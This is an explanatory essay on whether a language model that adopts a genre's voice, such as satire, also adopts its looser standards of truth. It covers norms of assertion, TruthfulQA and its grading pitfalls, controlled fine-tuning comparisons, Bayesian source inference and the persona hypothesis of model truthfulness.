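# Register contamination: whether a language model that takes on a genre's voice also takes on its standards of truth

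## Registers and the standards of truth that come with them

Register contamination is the hypothesis that a language model that takes on a genre's voice also takes on that genre's standards for stating things as true. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. It learns to do this from enormous collections of writing, including encyclopedias, news, recipes, forum arguments and jokes. Companies build chatbots on these models, and users often ask a chatbot to write in a particular voice, such as a sarcastic one or that of a satirical newspaper. Satirical newspapers print false sentences on purpose. Experiments are needed to test whether a model that borrows their voice also becomes more likely to state falsehoods, a question that is easily confused with some related ones.

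The phrase "register contamination" has no established use in linguistics or machine learning, though "contamination" alone does in machine learning. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as any leak of information that signals the correct answer to at least one question in a test. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small models on web text that contained varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test, and the models' scores on the test rose. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explains the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, used "language contamination" for foreign-language text in supposedly English collections. In these uses, the contaminant is text that got in where it did not belong. A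 satirical article may belong in a training collection, and the worry about registers is that a model will carry the article's way of making claims, which is harmless there, into answers that somebody relies on.

### Register, genre, style and tone

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad use the three terms in the title for three ways of looking at a text. A register is a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, including the purposes people have in that situation. To describe one, an analyst sets out the situation, finds the words and structures that are common throughout the texts, and then explains why the situation favours them. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are dealing with each other directly. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular, and her own feelings are irrelevant, so those features are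 scarce in news reports but still appear. Registers differ in how often they use particular features, and very few have a word or construction that no other register uses.

Biber and Conrad use "genre" for the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes, and "style" for features that reflect the taste of an author or a period and serve no particular function in the situation. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Register Always Matters* that language model researchers mostly say "genre" where these linguists say "register". The two words usually refer to the same categories of text.

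Tone is narrower than register. It is how an answer sounds (warm, sarcastic, formal), as distinct from what it claims. "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and "100 °C at sea level, champ, same as last week" differ in tone but make the same claim about water. A register is tied to a situation, which includes a reader with expectations, some of them about truth.

Biber and Conrad argue that the situation comes before the language. People use pronouns and questions, for example, because they are already talking to someone. For a language model, the order is closer to the reverse. An instruction to sound like a satirical newspaper supplies the linguistic features without the situation. There is no masthead, no regular reader who knows the paper, and perhaps no intention to joke. The hypothesis of register contamination concerns what takes the place of the missing situation.

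### Norms of assertion

A norm of assertion is a rule about when a speaker may state something as true. Paul Grice included one among his maxims of ordinary conversation. His maxim of quality, as quoted in Gunlogson's *De-Maxim-izing Quality*, is "Try to make your contribution one that is true", and it forbids saying what one believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. Timothy Williamson proposed the stricter rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. That would explain why it is wrong to tell a friend flatly that her lottery ticket lost when one knows only the odds. It also fits the way speakers retreat when questioned. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, someone who falls back on "I think" or "probably" has replaced the original claim with a weaker one.

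Many philosophers think Williamson's requirement is too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out rival norms that require only truth, belief, or justification, and it describes a case that suggests the requirement depends on the stakes. You defrost a curry that you remember cooking for a vegan dinner a month ago, though you are not quite sure. "There is no cheese in this curry" seems fine to say to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but terrible to say to one with a deadly allergy. Some philosophers conclude that the norm itself varies with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* covers objections to this view. John Turri holds that assertion always requires knowledge and that people in less demanding settings are doing something else, such as conjecturing, while Herman Cappelen doubts that assertion is a single kind of act.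 On any of these views, two sentences of identical form may have very different backing, and a reader needs to know which kind a sentence has.

John Searle deals with the extreme case, where a writer offers no backing whatever. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, sets a *New York Times* report beside the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel. The reporter commits herself to the truth of what she writes and to believing it, she must be able to produce evidence, and she should be telling readers something they do not already know. Murdoch owes her readers none of this, yet she is not lying. She pretends to make assertions, without any intent to deceive, under conventions that suspend the usual commitments. (*Predelli on Fictional Discourse (2022)* reports that this account once had many defenders and still has some.)

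Two other points Searle makes are important for language models. He holds that a text is fiction because of the author's intention, not because of any property of the words. A model in training receives only the words. The surrounding text often reveals that intention, but it doesn't have to. Searle also notes that fictional genres differ in how far their authors commit to facts. He judges what an author is committed to by what would count as a mistake. If Sherlock Holmes goes from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, but it is not a mistake that Holmes never existed.

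The words "know", "believe" and "pretend" fit a language model awkwardly, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on whether a model does any of these things. A model's norm of assertion in a given voice can be defined by its behaviour, as the pattern of when it states something flatly, when it hedges and when it declines to answer, measured against what it can get right in a neutral voice.

### Why "looser" is too simple

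The table compares four registers on four points that come out of this philosophy. The entries are rough generalisations about ordinary practice, not measurements.

| Register | Sincerity | Evidence expected | Hedging | Correction by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | The writer stands behind each sentence | Published sources | Sparing; disputed claims go to named people | Editors and later editions; on Wikipedia, almost any reader |
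| Satirical headline | A pretended news report, with a real point behind it | None for the literal claim | None; the joke needs a straight face | Nobody corrects the joke, only people who repeat it as news |
| Meme | Anything from a plain joke to a heartfelt slogan, often left unclear | Usually none beyond "I know that feeling" | Almost none; there is no room | Occasional; people tend to answer with another meme |
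| Forum reply | Mostly sincere, with sarcasm and trolling mixed in | Personal experience often suffices; some forums demand far more | Frequent ("I think", "worked for me") | Replies, votes and moderators, sometimes within minutes |

These registers can't be ranked simply from the strict encyclopedia down to the careless rest, because the satirical headline is worded as firmly as the encyclopedia. Parody needs that firm wording to work. In 2022 the satirical newspaper The Onion filed a brief with the US Supreme Court in support of Anthony Novak, an Ohio man whom police had arrested over a parody of their Facebook page. In a passage that Fortune (2022) quotes, the brief argued that for parody to work, "it has to plausibly mimic the original", and gave The Onion's imitation of the dry style of Associated Press stories as an example. According to the History News Network's *The Writer of "The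 Onion" SCOTUS Brief Takes Parody Seriously*, the brief said that good satire fools readers at first and then lets them laugh at their own gullibility, and that a disclaimer at the top would ruin this effect.

Satire signals that it is insincere, but much of the signal comes from outside any one sentence, from the paper's name, the mounting absurdity of the story, and what the reader already knows about the world. A paragraph taken out of the story and separated from the paper's name is a confident false statement in good journalistic prose. The legal test for parody also depends on what the reader would understand. Mediaite's *‘The Onion’ Files Hilariously Epic Amicus Brief in SCOTUS Case* quotes the appeals court in Novak's case, which said that parody calls for a "reasonable reader" standard and rejected a standard set by the most gullible person on Facebook.

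Some online forums enforce strict standards of truth. On the Reddit forum AskHistorians, moderators delete thin or speculative answers, and contributors must provide sources when asked. A wrong proof on MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, is likely to draw an objection from someone who works on the subject. These communities can be stricter than many newspapers, yet they belong to the same broad register as a thread where strangers guess at what a rash might be. Biber and Conrad allow for such differences because they recognize no single correct level of generality for defining a register. They count both "textbooks" and "graduate-level textbooks in sociolinguistics" as registers. Gracheva (2023) also stresses how much variation there is within registers and even within single texts. Researchers often label web text much more coarsely. Myntti and colleagues' scheme puts discussion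 forums into one class and has no main class for satire or memes.

Register contamination may not be a single effect, because the four columns can vary separately. A model might carry over some of a register's habits and drop others. Satire's flat confidence without its signals would be about the worst combination, since a reader would have no cue to discount it. The forum habit of writing "I think" and "worked for me" could even lead a model to state uncertainty more openly. A finding about one of these registers is therefore weak evidence about the others, which have to be tested separately.

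### Where a voice enters a model

A model learns most of what it knows about registers in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large text collection. Developers then fine-tune, or further train, the model on a smaller, chosen set of texts or example answers, which can give it a consistent voice. A chatbot's operator can also set a voice with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt doesn't change the trained model and affects only the text it writes while the prompt is part of its input.

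*Designing Statistical Language Learners* (1996) noted that the parameters of a probabilistic language model generally depend on the type of text it models. It recommended training a model on one register and trusting the results only in that register, and it used encyclopedia entries for both training and testing. Developers of general-purpose chatbots instead train them on nearly everything, and users then ask for one voice at a time.

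### Claim uptake, standard shift and general damage

In 2021, ResFrac reposted The Onion's article "Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day", whose photograph shows a geophysicist who advised the company. In May 2024, ResFrac added a note welcoming its "AI visitors", because Google's AI Overview was listing the page as a source for the advice. If a developer fine-tuned a model on this article and a few hundred others like it, several different things could go wrong.

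A user might ask in plain words how many rocks a person should eat, and the model might soberly reply that geologists recommend one small rock a day. This is claim uptake, in which the model repeats as fact a false statement found in a text. The error does not depend on the voice of the answer, and the same model may be reliable about everything the articles did not mention.

Or the model might answer the rock question correctly. Asked plainly, it also says correctly that dried kidney beans need boiling because undercooked ones are poisonous. Then a user who is about to cook dinner asks the same thing but requests the answer in the voice of a deadpan newspaper, and the model replies that experts consider an overnight soak sufficient, even though no article in the training set mentioned beans. This is standard shift, in which a model that can answer correctly in a neutral voice answers less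 accurately, or less carefully, in another. In a milder version that is easier to miss, the advice stays right but loses a warning or a "probably" that the neutral answer contained.

The fine-tuning might also have made the model worse overall, so that it fails the bean question in every voice and makes arithmetic mistakes too. This is general damage, a loss of ability caused by the training itself, and fine-tuning on a few hundred insurance letters might have caused it too.

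Only standard shift is register contamination proper, because it alone depends on the voice in which the model answers. In claim uptake, the model learns a particular falsehood, which a developer can fix by removing or correcting the article it came from. General damage calls for gentler training, whatever the register. Deleting the article about rocks would not fix a standard shift that affects answers about beans. All three can occur in one model at once, so a report that a model "got less truthful after training on satire" is not enough to tell which of them occurred. Even a clear standard shift leaves its cause open, since a model may do worse in Shakespearean English because the style is hard to keep up rather than because it has adopted Elizabethan standards of evidence.

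Whether a false statement is an error also depends on what the user wanted. If someone asks for a spoof news story about beans, bad cooking advice in it is no more an error than Holmes is, but the same advice is a dangerous error if the user wants to know how to cook beans and would like the answer to be funny. Searle's test still works here, but applying it requires knowing what the user wanted, which the wording of a request does not always make clear.

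## How to test whether a voice has changed a model's accuracy

To distinguish claim uptake, standard shift and general damage, researchers need questions with known answers, several versions of the same model, and a way to mark answers regardless of how they sound. Many take their questions from the TruthfulQA test, which suits this purpose in some ways but is misleading in others.

### TruthfulQA

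*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you smash a mirror or whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The questions are meant to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so TruthfulQA holds every voice to roughly the standard of Wikipedia or a scientific article.

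In the main version, a model writes a short answer and people grade it. Lin and colleagues graded the answers themselves, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, such as "mostly true". Each label had a fixed score between 0 and 1, and an answer counted as true if it scored at least 0.5. They also judged whether each answer was informative. A human participant gave true answers 94% of the time. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt that urged care, did so 58% of the time.

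Larger models did worse on TruthfulQA. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 37% of the questions, and the largest to 20%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest answered that you smash a mirror, which is true, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that larger models learn to imitate what people write more exactly, including the errors. To check whether odd wording was the cause instead, they changed one to three words in the questions to make ordinary ones, for example asking what mops can be used for instead of broomsticks. Larger models did better on these. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that recent models seem to improve with size on the original test, even before fine-tuning.

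Human grading is slow, so many researchers use a multiple-choice version. The scoring called MC1 uses the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, rather than text the model writes. The model gets a question right if the one true answer has the highest probability. The lists hold between 2 and 13 answers, according to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). Random guessing gets about 22.6%, so GPT-4chan, a model trained on forum posts, scored no better than chance at 22.5%.

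A drawback of using MC1 to test a voice is that the model never has to write in that voice. A model whose standards slip only when it writes as a deadpan newspaper could still score well. Requesting the voice in the prompt doesn't fix this, because the listed answers are in plain prose. All of them are improbable in that voice, so small accidents of wording may decide which one the model rates most probable.

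### Evasive and contrary answers

Lin and colleagues count "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would score 100%, so they also report how many answers were both true and informative. The second figure matters a great deal when the voices differ, as their results for the largest GPT-3 show.

| Prompt | True | True and informative |
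|---|---|---|
| Plain questions and answers | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| A chat between two users | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| A blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| A professor who avoids myths and declines when unsure | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Sample answers from a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |

The casual chat format is more than twice as truthful as the plain format on the first measure. It scores only five points higher on the second, because a quarter of the chat answers were uninformative. The conspiracy theorist prompt scores lower than the plain format on both measures, but it supplied false claims as well as a voice, so the result can't isolate the effect of the voice.

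Even the five points are doubtful. Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 in the plain format and discarding those it consistently got right, which put that format at a disadvantage. On the other 380 questions, the plain format's average truth score was 0.28, against 0.21 on the full set, while the chat's barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.49. Selecting questions that a model gets wrong in one voice biases the comparison in favor of every other voice.

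Altering a model can also make it seem more accurate than it is. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a "refusal trap" in activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state while it writes. One steering method raised the share of true answers from Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, but refusals also rose to 31% of its outputs.

A contrary voice has a different advantage, because the questions are about misconceptions and "no" is often right. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined a newer version of the test, which offers one true and one false answer to each question. The test's makers introduced this version after a critic pointed out that picking the odd one out worked well on the old lists of answers. A simple classifier that saw only six surface features of an answer, including its length and number of negations, told true from false 68.9% of the time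 without seeing the question, compared with 50% for guessing. The project's web page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports 83% accuracy from a language model fine-tuned to pick the true answer without seeing the question.

A sneering forum voice that answers most questions with "nope" could score higher on TruthfulQA while becoming less reliable about everything else. Even a slight change in wording may cause a model to deny too much. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), a prompt that sounded doubtful ("I saw something today that claimed...") led a model to reject 44% of true claims. A test of a voice therefore needs many questions whose correct answer is yes.

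### The four models to compare

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a deadpan newspaper voice makes a cooking assistant less accurate. The developer needs both good questions and four versions of one model, and asks each version the same questions.

| Model | Further training | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Ignorance, since a question it already got wrong cannot count as a loss |
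| Same-data control | Conversations about cooking in a neutral tone | General damage from this amount of training, if it does as well as the original |
| Toned model | The same conversations, rewritten in the newspaper's voice | Standard shift, if it does as well as the control. If it does worse, claim uptake is not the reason, because both models saw the same claims |
| Raw-genre model | Real satirical articles | Claim uptake from the articles, if it does as well as the toned model |

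The difference in accuracy between the control and the toned model matters most. Fine-tuning on almost anything can reduce accuracy somewhat, and a developer who skips the control will attribute that loss to the tone. This bears on the dispute over whether warm-sounding models are less accurate.

That gap is reliable only if the rewriting preserves the claims in the neutral answers. A person or another language model rewriting them as newspaper prose may replace the warning about undercooked beans with a joke. The toned model then learns from worse advice as well as a different tone, so somebody has to compare the claims in the two sets before training starts.

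A gap could also arise because the unusual style made the model less accurate in every voice. To test for this, each model should answer every question in both the newspaper voice and a plain one. If the toned model trails the control by just as much in the plain voice, a shift in standards does not explain the gap.

The raw-genre model is the closest to what people worry about, but its results are the hardest to interpret because satirical articles differ from cooking conversations in length, topic and layout as well as tone. If this model does badly, the developer can search the articles for its wrong answers. Any wrong answers that do not appear there need an explanation other than the model learning false claims from the articles.

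### An invented example

In an invented example, the original model answers 640 of 800 questions correctly, the control 610 and the toned model 600. Without the control, a researcher would attribute all 40 lost answers, or five percentage points, to the newspaper voice. With the control, the researcher can attribute 30 of them to fine-tuning itself and 10, a little over one percentage point, to the tone.

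These totals hide how many answers changed. Say that the toned model loses 70 answers that the original had right and gains 30 that it had wrong. Both models are then right on 570 questions and wrong on 130, and those 700 questions say nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 100 that changed. If the training had made no real difference, losses and gains should split about evenly, like coin flips. The test measures how far they depart from that:

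(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 10,000 tries. A test that compared 80% with 75% as though the models had answered different questions would be much less sensitive, giving a probability of about 1 in 60.

This result measures the combined effect of fine-tuning and tone. The evidence for an effect of tone alone, a net loss of 10 answers, is weaker. If the toned model lost 45 of the control's right answers and gained 35 others (also invented numbers), the same formula would give 10² / 80 = 1.25, and chance would produce a value at least that large about a quarter of the time. At those rates, a developer would need roughly 5,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. TruthfulQA has 817, so a study that finds no effect of tone on it may have been too small to detect one.

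McNemar's test also doesn't account for random variation between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different order might raise or lower the number of correct answers by several. Because the effect is only 10 answers, the developer should train each version more than once.

### Whether the model knew the answer

Standard shift requires that the model could have answered correctly in a neutral voice. One right answer is weak evidence of that, since it might have been a lucky guess. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question six times, once taking its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. They treated the model as knowing the answer if all six replies were right and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. Llama 3.1 8B was right all six times on 66% of the questions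 in one trivia collection and 31% in a harder one.

Simhi and colleagues then tested this division by steering the models towards factual answers, which should help only if the models already have the facts. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had seemed to know, and 5% to 7% on the others. Most errors in both groups remained, so the six-answer test is useful for sorting errors but does not reliably show what a model knows.

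With new prompts, three small models got between 3% and 14% of the known questions wrong. Some prompts imitated a hesitant, rambling user, some cast the model as Bob, a weak student who only needs to pass, and others just asked for accuracy. Even the requests for accuracy caused errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt demanded "truthful and meticulously accurate" answers.

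The persona prompts did not reliably cause more errors than the requests for accuracy. On the harder questions, Mistral 7B failed 12.5% of the time with personas and 9.7% with requests for accuracy, but on the trivia questions Llama failed slightly less often with personas (4.9% against 5.3%). Much of the loss seems to come from any change to the prompt. There is also a selection effect, as with the TruthfulQA questions, because choosing only questions that a model got right six times out of six means its score starts at 100% and can only fall.

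The right baseline for a voice is therefore a second neutral prompt, worded differently from the one that selected the questions. If the model gets 9% of known questions wrong in the newspaper voice and 7% wrong under the second neutral prompt, the voice accounts for two percentage points. *HACK* doesn't show how large the difference would be for satire. In Simhi and colleagues' example of a persona, the user rambles, and nobody asks the model to do the same.

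### Graders that mistake style for truth

When a model writes freely in a voice, the voice may influence how its answers are graded. Lin and colleagues trained an automatic grader, GPT-judge, on thousands of human verdicts. Its verdicts matched human ones on 96% of the largest GPT-3's plain answers but on only 80% of the model's blog-post answers. GPT-judge marked as false a blog-post answer in which the model named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, added "I'm kidding", and gave the Atlantic salmon instead.

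On blog posts, the grader mostly made the opposite error, accepting posts that people had rejected. It called 40.5% of them true, while people accepted 35.7%. On the plain answers, the two figures were almost identical (20.6% and 20.4%). A shift of nearly five points in a grader's bias between voices could by itself produce almost the whole loss in the invented example, or hide it.

*Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin, 2023) tests how well a grader can judge truth from style alone. Lee and colleagues computed 220 linguistic features of GPT-3's answers to TruthfulQA, such as the variety of adjectives, and trained a classifier to label the answers true or false from these features, without evaluating the claims. It labelled 75.6% of the largest model's answers correctly. Calling every answer false would have been right 77% of the time, because 642 of the 836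 answers were false. When they trained the classifier on TruthfulQA and applied it to elementary science questions, or the reverse, accuracy fell to about 25%. This is what one would expect from a classifier that had mostly learned to repeat the more common label, and they concede that theirs often leaned towards one label.

The study is poor evidence that falsehood has a recognisable style, but better evidence of how a grader goes wrong. A grader that relies on stylistic cues can look accurate on the answers it learned from and fail on a different set, such as answers written in a deadpan newspaper voice.

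It helps to give the grader the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3, a large model, grade answers to hard mathematics problems with and without a reference answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true verdicts, it scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. This result may not carry over to sarcastic cooking advice, so the developer should still test the grader directly by writing true and false claims in both voices and checking whether its verdicts change with the tone.

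### Hedging and calibration

Accuracy scores don't capture milder shifts in standards, such as dropping a warning or a "probably". TruthfulQA's graders give a flat falsehood 0 and a hedged one 0.2, but both fall below the 0.5 cut-off, so both count as "false" in the published percentages.

A fuller test counts hedges and missing warnings as well as errors, with separate counts for right and wrong answers. Hedging is useful to readers when it is more common on wrong answers. If a model writing in a forum voice added "I think" to every sentence, it would look careful, but the hedges wouldn't help readers tell which answers were likely to be wrong. A model writing in a satirical voice might make no more errors than it does in a plain voice, but state them all without hedging.

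A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers can measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or from the confidence those words express, and a voice might change one without changing the other. Using the probabilities and related measures, Simhi and colleagues found that 9% to 43% of errors on known questions came with high certainty.

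They also found that fine-tuning can make this worse without any special tone. In the original Mistral 7B, about a fifth of such errors had a probability of 0.5 or more. In the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, about a fifth had 0.9 or more. If a newspaper-voiced model is overconfident, its developer will need the same-data control again to find out whether the voice caused it.

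## How a model infers a speaker's reliability from the way a text is written

Taking on a voice could lower a model's accuracy because a text is easier to predict if you know who wrote it. A headline that starts with "Area Man" probably continues with a joke, and a page that starts with a Latin species name probably continues with facts. A model that has learned such patterns may treat a request for a satirical voice as evidence about the speaker and predict what that speaker would say.

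### Guessing the source

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article has one author, whom the text doesn't identify. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the model's internal state partway through an article 98% of the time. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output fitted that type's beliefs. The model had learned to stay consistent with one author at a time, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

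An ideal predictor would do this by weighing the possible sources:

P(answer | context) = sum over sources of P(answer | source, question) × P(source | context)

The context is everything in the model's input, including the question and the voice. The first term on the right is how likely a particular source is to give that answer, and the second is how likely it is that this source is speaking. The formula assumes that the voice matters only as a clue to the source. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses similar reasoning to explain how models pick up a task from examples in a prompt. Training pushes a real network towards predictions like these because they are better, although the network doesn't keep a list of sources and multiply probabilities.

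Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated the gain for a simple case. Each training text states two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of text it is reading will predict the second one better. When there are very many possible answers, the average saving is

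H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per answer. This peaks at one bit when half the texts are unreliable. If only 2% are, it is 0.14 bits, a small gain that recurs throughout training. Small models did learn the distinction, but late. With 99% of texts correct, a model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps and began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500.

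### An invented example

Suppose a model has learned from two sources. An encyclopedic source gives the right answer 95% of the time and a satirical one 30% of the time. Before seeing any evidence of voice, the model puts a weight of 0.98 on the encyclopedia and 0.02 on the satirist, so its expected accuracy is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.937

Then a user asks for a deadpan newspaper voice, which is 50 times likelier under satire. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the satirist's weight by 50. That makes it 1.00 against the encyclopedia's 0.98, or 50.5% and 49.5% once they are rescaled to add up to one:

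0.495 × 0.95 + 0.505 × 0.30 = 0.622

Expected accuracy falls from about 94% to about 62%, although the model has learned nothing new about any question.

| How many times likelier the voice is under satire | Weight on satire | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 94% |
| 5 | 9% | 89% |
| 50 | 51% | 62% |
| 500 | 91% | 36% |

Five independent turns of phrase, each a little over twice as likely in satire, would be enough to reach a ratio of 50. The model's own words also become part of the context as it writes, so continuing in a voice adds to the evidence for that voice.

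These figures assume that the model picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. Many tests instead take the most probable answer, which can hide the effect. If every question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one, with the same odds for every question, the voice would not change any answers on such a test until the ratio reached about 110. Beyond that, the model would get every question wrong. Real questions vary, so the model would first start getting wrong the questions on which it was already nearly undecided.

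The accuracy of a text's claims is also evidence about the speaker. In this example, the satirist is 14 times as likely as the encyclopedia to make a false statement (0.70 against 0.05), and the encyclopedia is about three times as likely as the satirist to make a correct one. If the conversation already contains three correct statements in the deadpan voice, and the model recognises them as correct, the weight on satire falls back to about 3% and expected accuracy rises back to 93%. A real satirical article has both the voice and the false claims of satire, whereas in a sarcastic but accurate answer the voice suggests satire and the claims suggest a reliable speaker.

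Real models respond to false claims in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B what language a person speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the probability of the right answer was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. All the sentences were equally plain, so the result shows that a model can infer a context's reliability from its content. The experiment didn't test how much the voice of a text would add.

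### When the effect disappears

In the example, the voice matters only because it predicts reliability. This is clearer with the speakers sorted by how reliable they are:

P(right | voice) = P(right | reliable) × P(reliable | voice) + P(right | unreliable) × P(unreliable | voice)

If speakers who use a voice are as likely to be reliable as speakers who don't, P(reliable | voice) equals P(reliable). Expected accuracy is then 93.7% in every voice, even a strange one.

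Training data can move a model towards this. Suppose the collection also contains the work of a comedian who is right 95% of the time and uses the same deadpan voice as the satirist. If there is as much of the comedian's writing as the satirist's, and it replaces some of the encyclopedia's, expected accuracy in that voice rises from 62% to 73%. Returning it to 94% would take 49 accurate texts in the voice for every satirical one. A developer might supply them by fine-tuning a chatbot on correct answers in many voices. Labelling each text with its source would also help, because the model would no longer have to guess the source from the voice.

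Register contamination should therefore occur only with some training collections. Its size depends on how strongly voice and accuracy are correlated in the text a model learned from, and on whether later training has removed the association the model learned.

### The persona hypothesis

The formula requires an estimate of how a source would answer the question, but satirical newspapers, for example, have published very little on how long to boil kidney beans. If a satirical voice lowers a model's accuracy on that question, the model must have learned more generally that speakers of this kind are unreliable on most subjects.

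Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed how a model could learn to infer a speaker's reliability from the way a text is written. Under their persona hypothesis, training text comes from many sources, each with its own beliefs and style. Sources that tend to be truthful also share other features, such as formality and agreement on certain facts. A model can therefore group them into a persona, infer from a context which persona is speaking, and answer accordingly, even on a topic it has never seen that source discuss. Under this hypothesis, the model can do this only if truthful sources share such features.

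Their first test used Alpaca, a version of Meta's first Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave it TruthfulQA questions and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true, using only its internal state while it processed the question. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, better than chance. The score rose as Alpaca processed more of the question, and including the answer improved it only slightly.

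This result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. Joshi and colleagues report that the probe's accuracy reached about 70%. In their fine-tuning experiment, Alpaca answered about 39% of the questions truthfully, so predicting "untrue" every time would have been right roughly 61% of the time. The probe may also be detecting something other than a speaker. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it picks up either the question's style or a false assumption in the question. It may also be picking up how hard the question is. The probe did better than chance within five of the six largest topics, but this doesn't rule out difficulty, since questions on the same topic can be easy or hard.

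The second, stronger test used two versions of Alpaca, one fine-tuned on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and the other on false answers to the same questions. Both were tested on the remaining 164 questions, and the training questions contained no facts that would help answer them. Two control versions were trained on the same number of examples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MS MARCO, a set of questions with answers from web pages. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. The last column covers 83 questions about misconceptions from a different collection, BIG-bench.

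| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | BIG-bench, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on true answers raised the share of answers that an automatic grader judged truthful from 39% to 74%, and training on false ones cut it to 10%. The model also improved on categories of question left out of the training. Training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that it selected behaviour the model already had instead of teaching it new facts. The controls show that practice at answering questions is not enough to make a model more truthful.

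The gain is less certain than the loss. It was 26 points when humans graded the answers and 35 with the automatic grader. Alpaca may also have picked up TruthfulQA's bias towards denials. On BIG-bench, which was used to check for this, the rise from 54.2% to 59.4% is well within the margin of error of about 11 points either way on each figure, while the fall to 30.7% is far outside it. The TriviaQA result is also a problem, because training on correct trivia answers made the model less truthful. This may be because trivia answers are short and definite, so training on them discourages a model from saying that a question rests on a myth.

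The drop in truthfulness is the more relevant result for register contamination. Training on a few hundred false answers made Alpaca less truthful about topics those answers never mentioned. It might learn from the content of satirical articles in the same way, but the experiment can't show what it would learn from their voice alone, because the false answers were written in ordinary prose.

### Arithmetic with and without a shared persona

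To test the second part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues built a training set in which they could control whether truthful sources had anything in common. It consists of equations written by invented speakers using invented operators. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 if the speaker is truthful and 1 if not. Each equation starts with a symbol that identifies the speaker.

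In one version of the collection, speakers with the truthful persona use the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and speakers with the untruthful persona use it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each speaker is truthful about some operators and untruthful about the rest, with little overlap between speakers, so it contains true equations but no generally truthful group of speakers.

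They then introduced four new speakers whom the model saw using only three of the four operators, and tested it on the fourth. In the collection with personas, the model tended to use the true meaning of the fourth operator for a speaker who had been truthful about the other three, and the false meaning for one who had been untruthful. Without personas there was no clear pattern, and the model even gave false answers for the most truthful new speaker, apparently because the training speaker who most resembled that one had been untruthful about the fourth operator.

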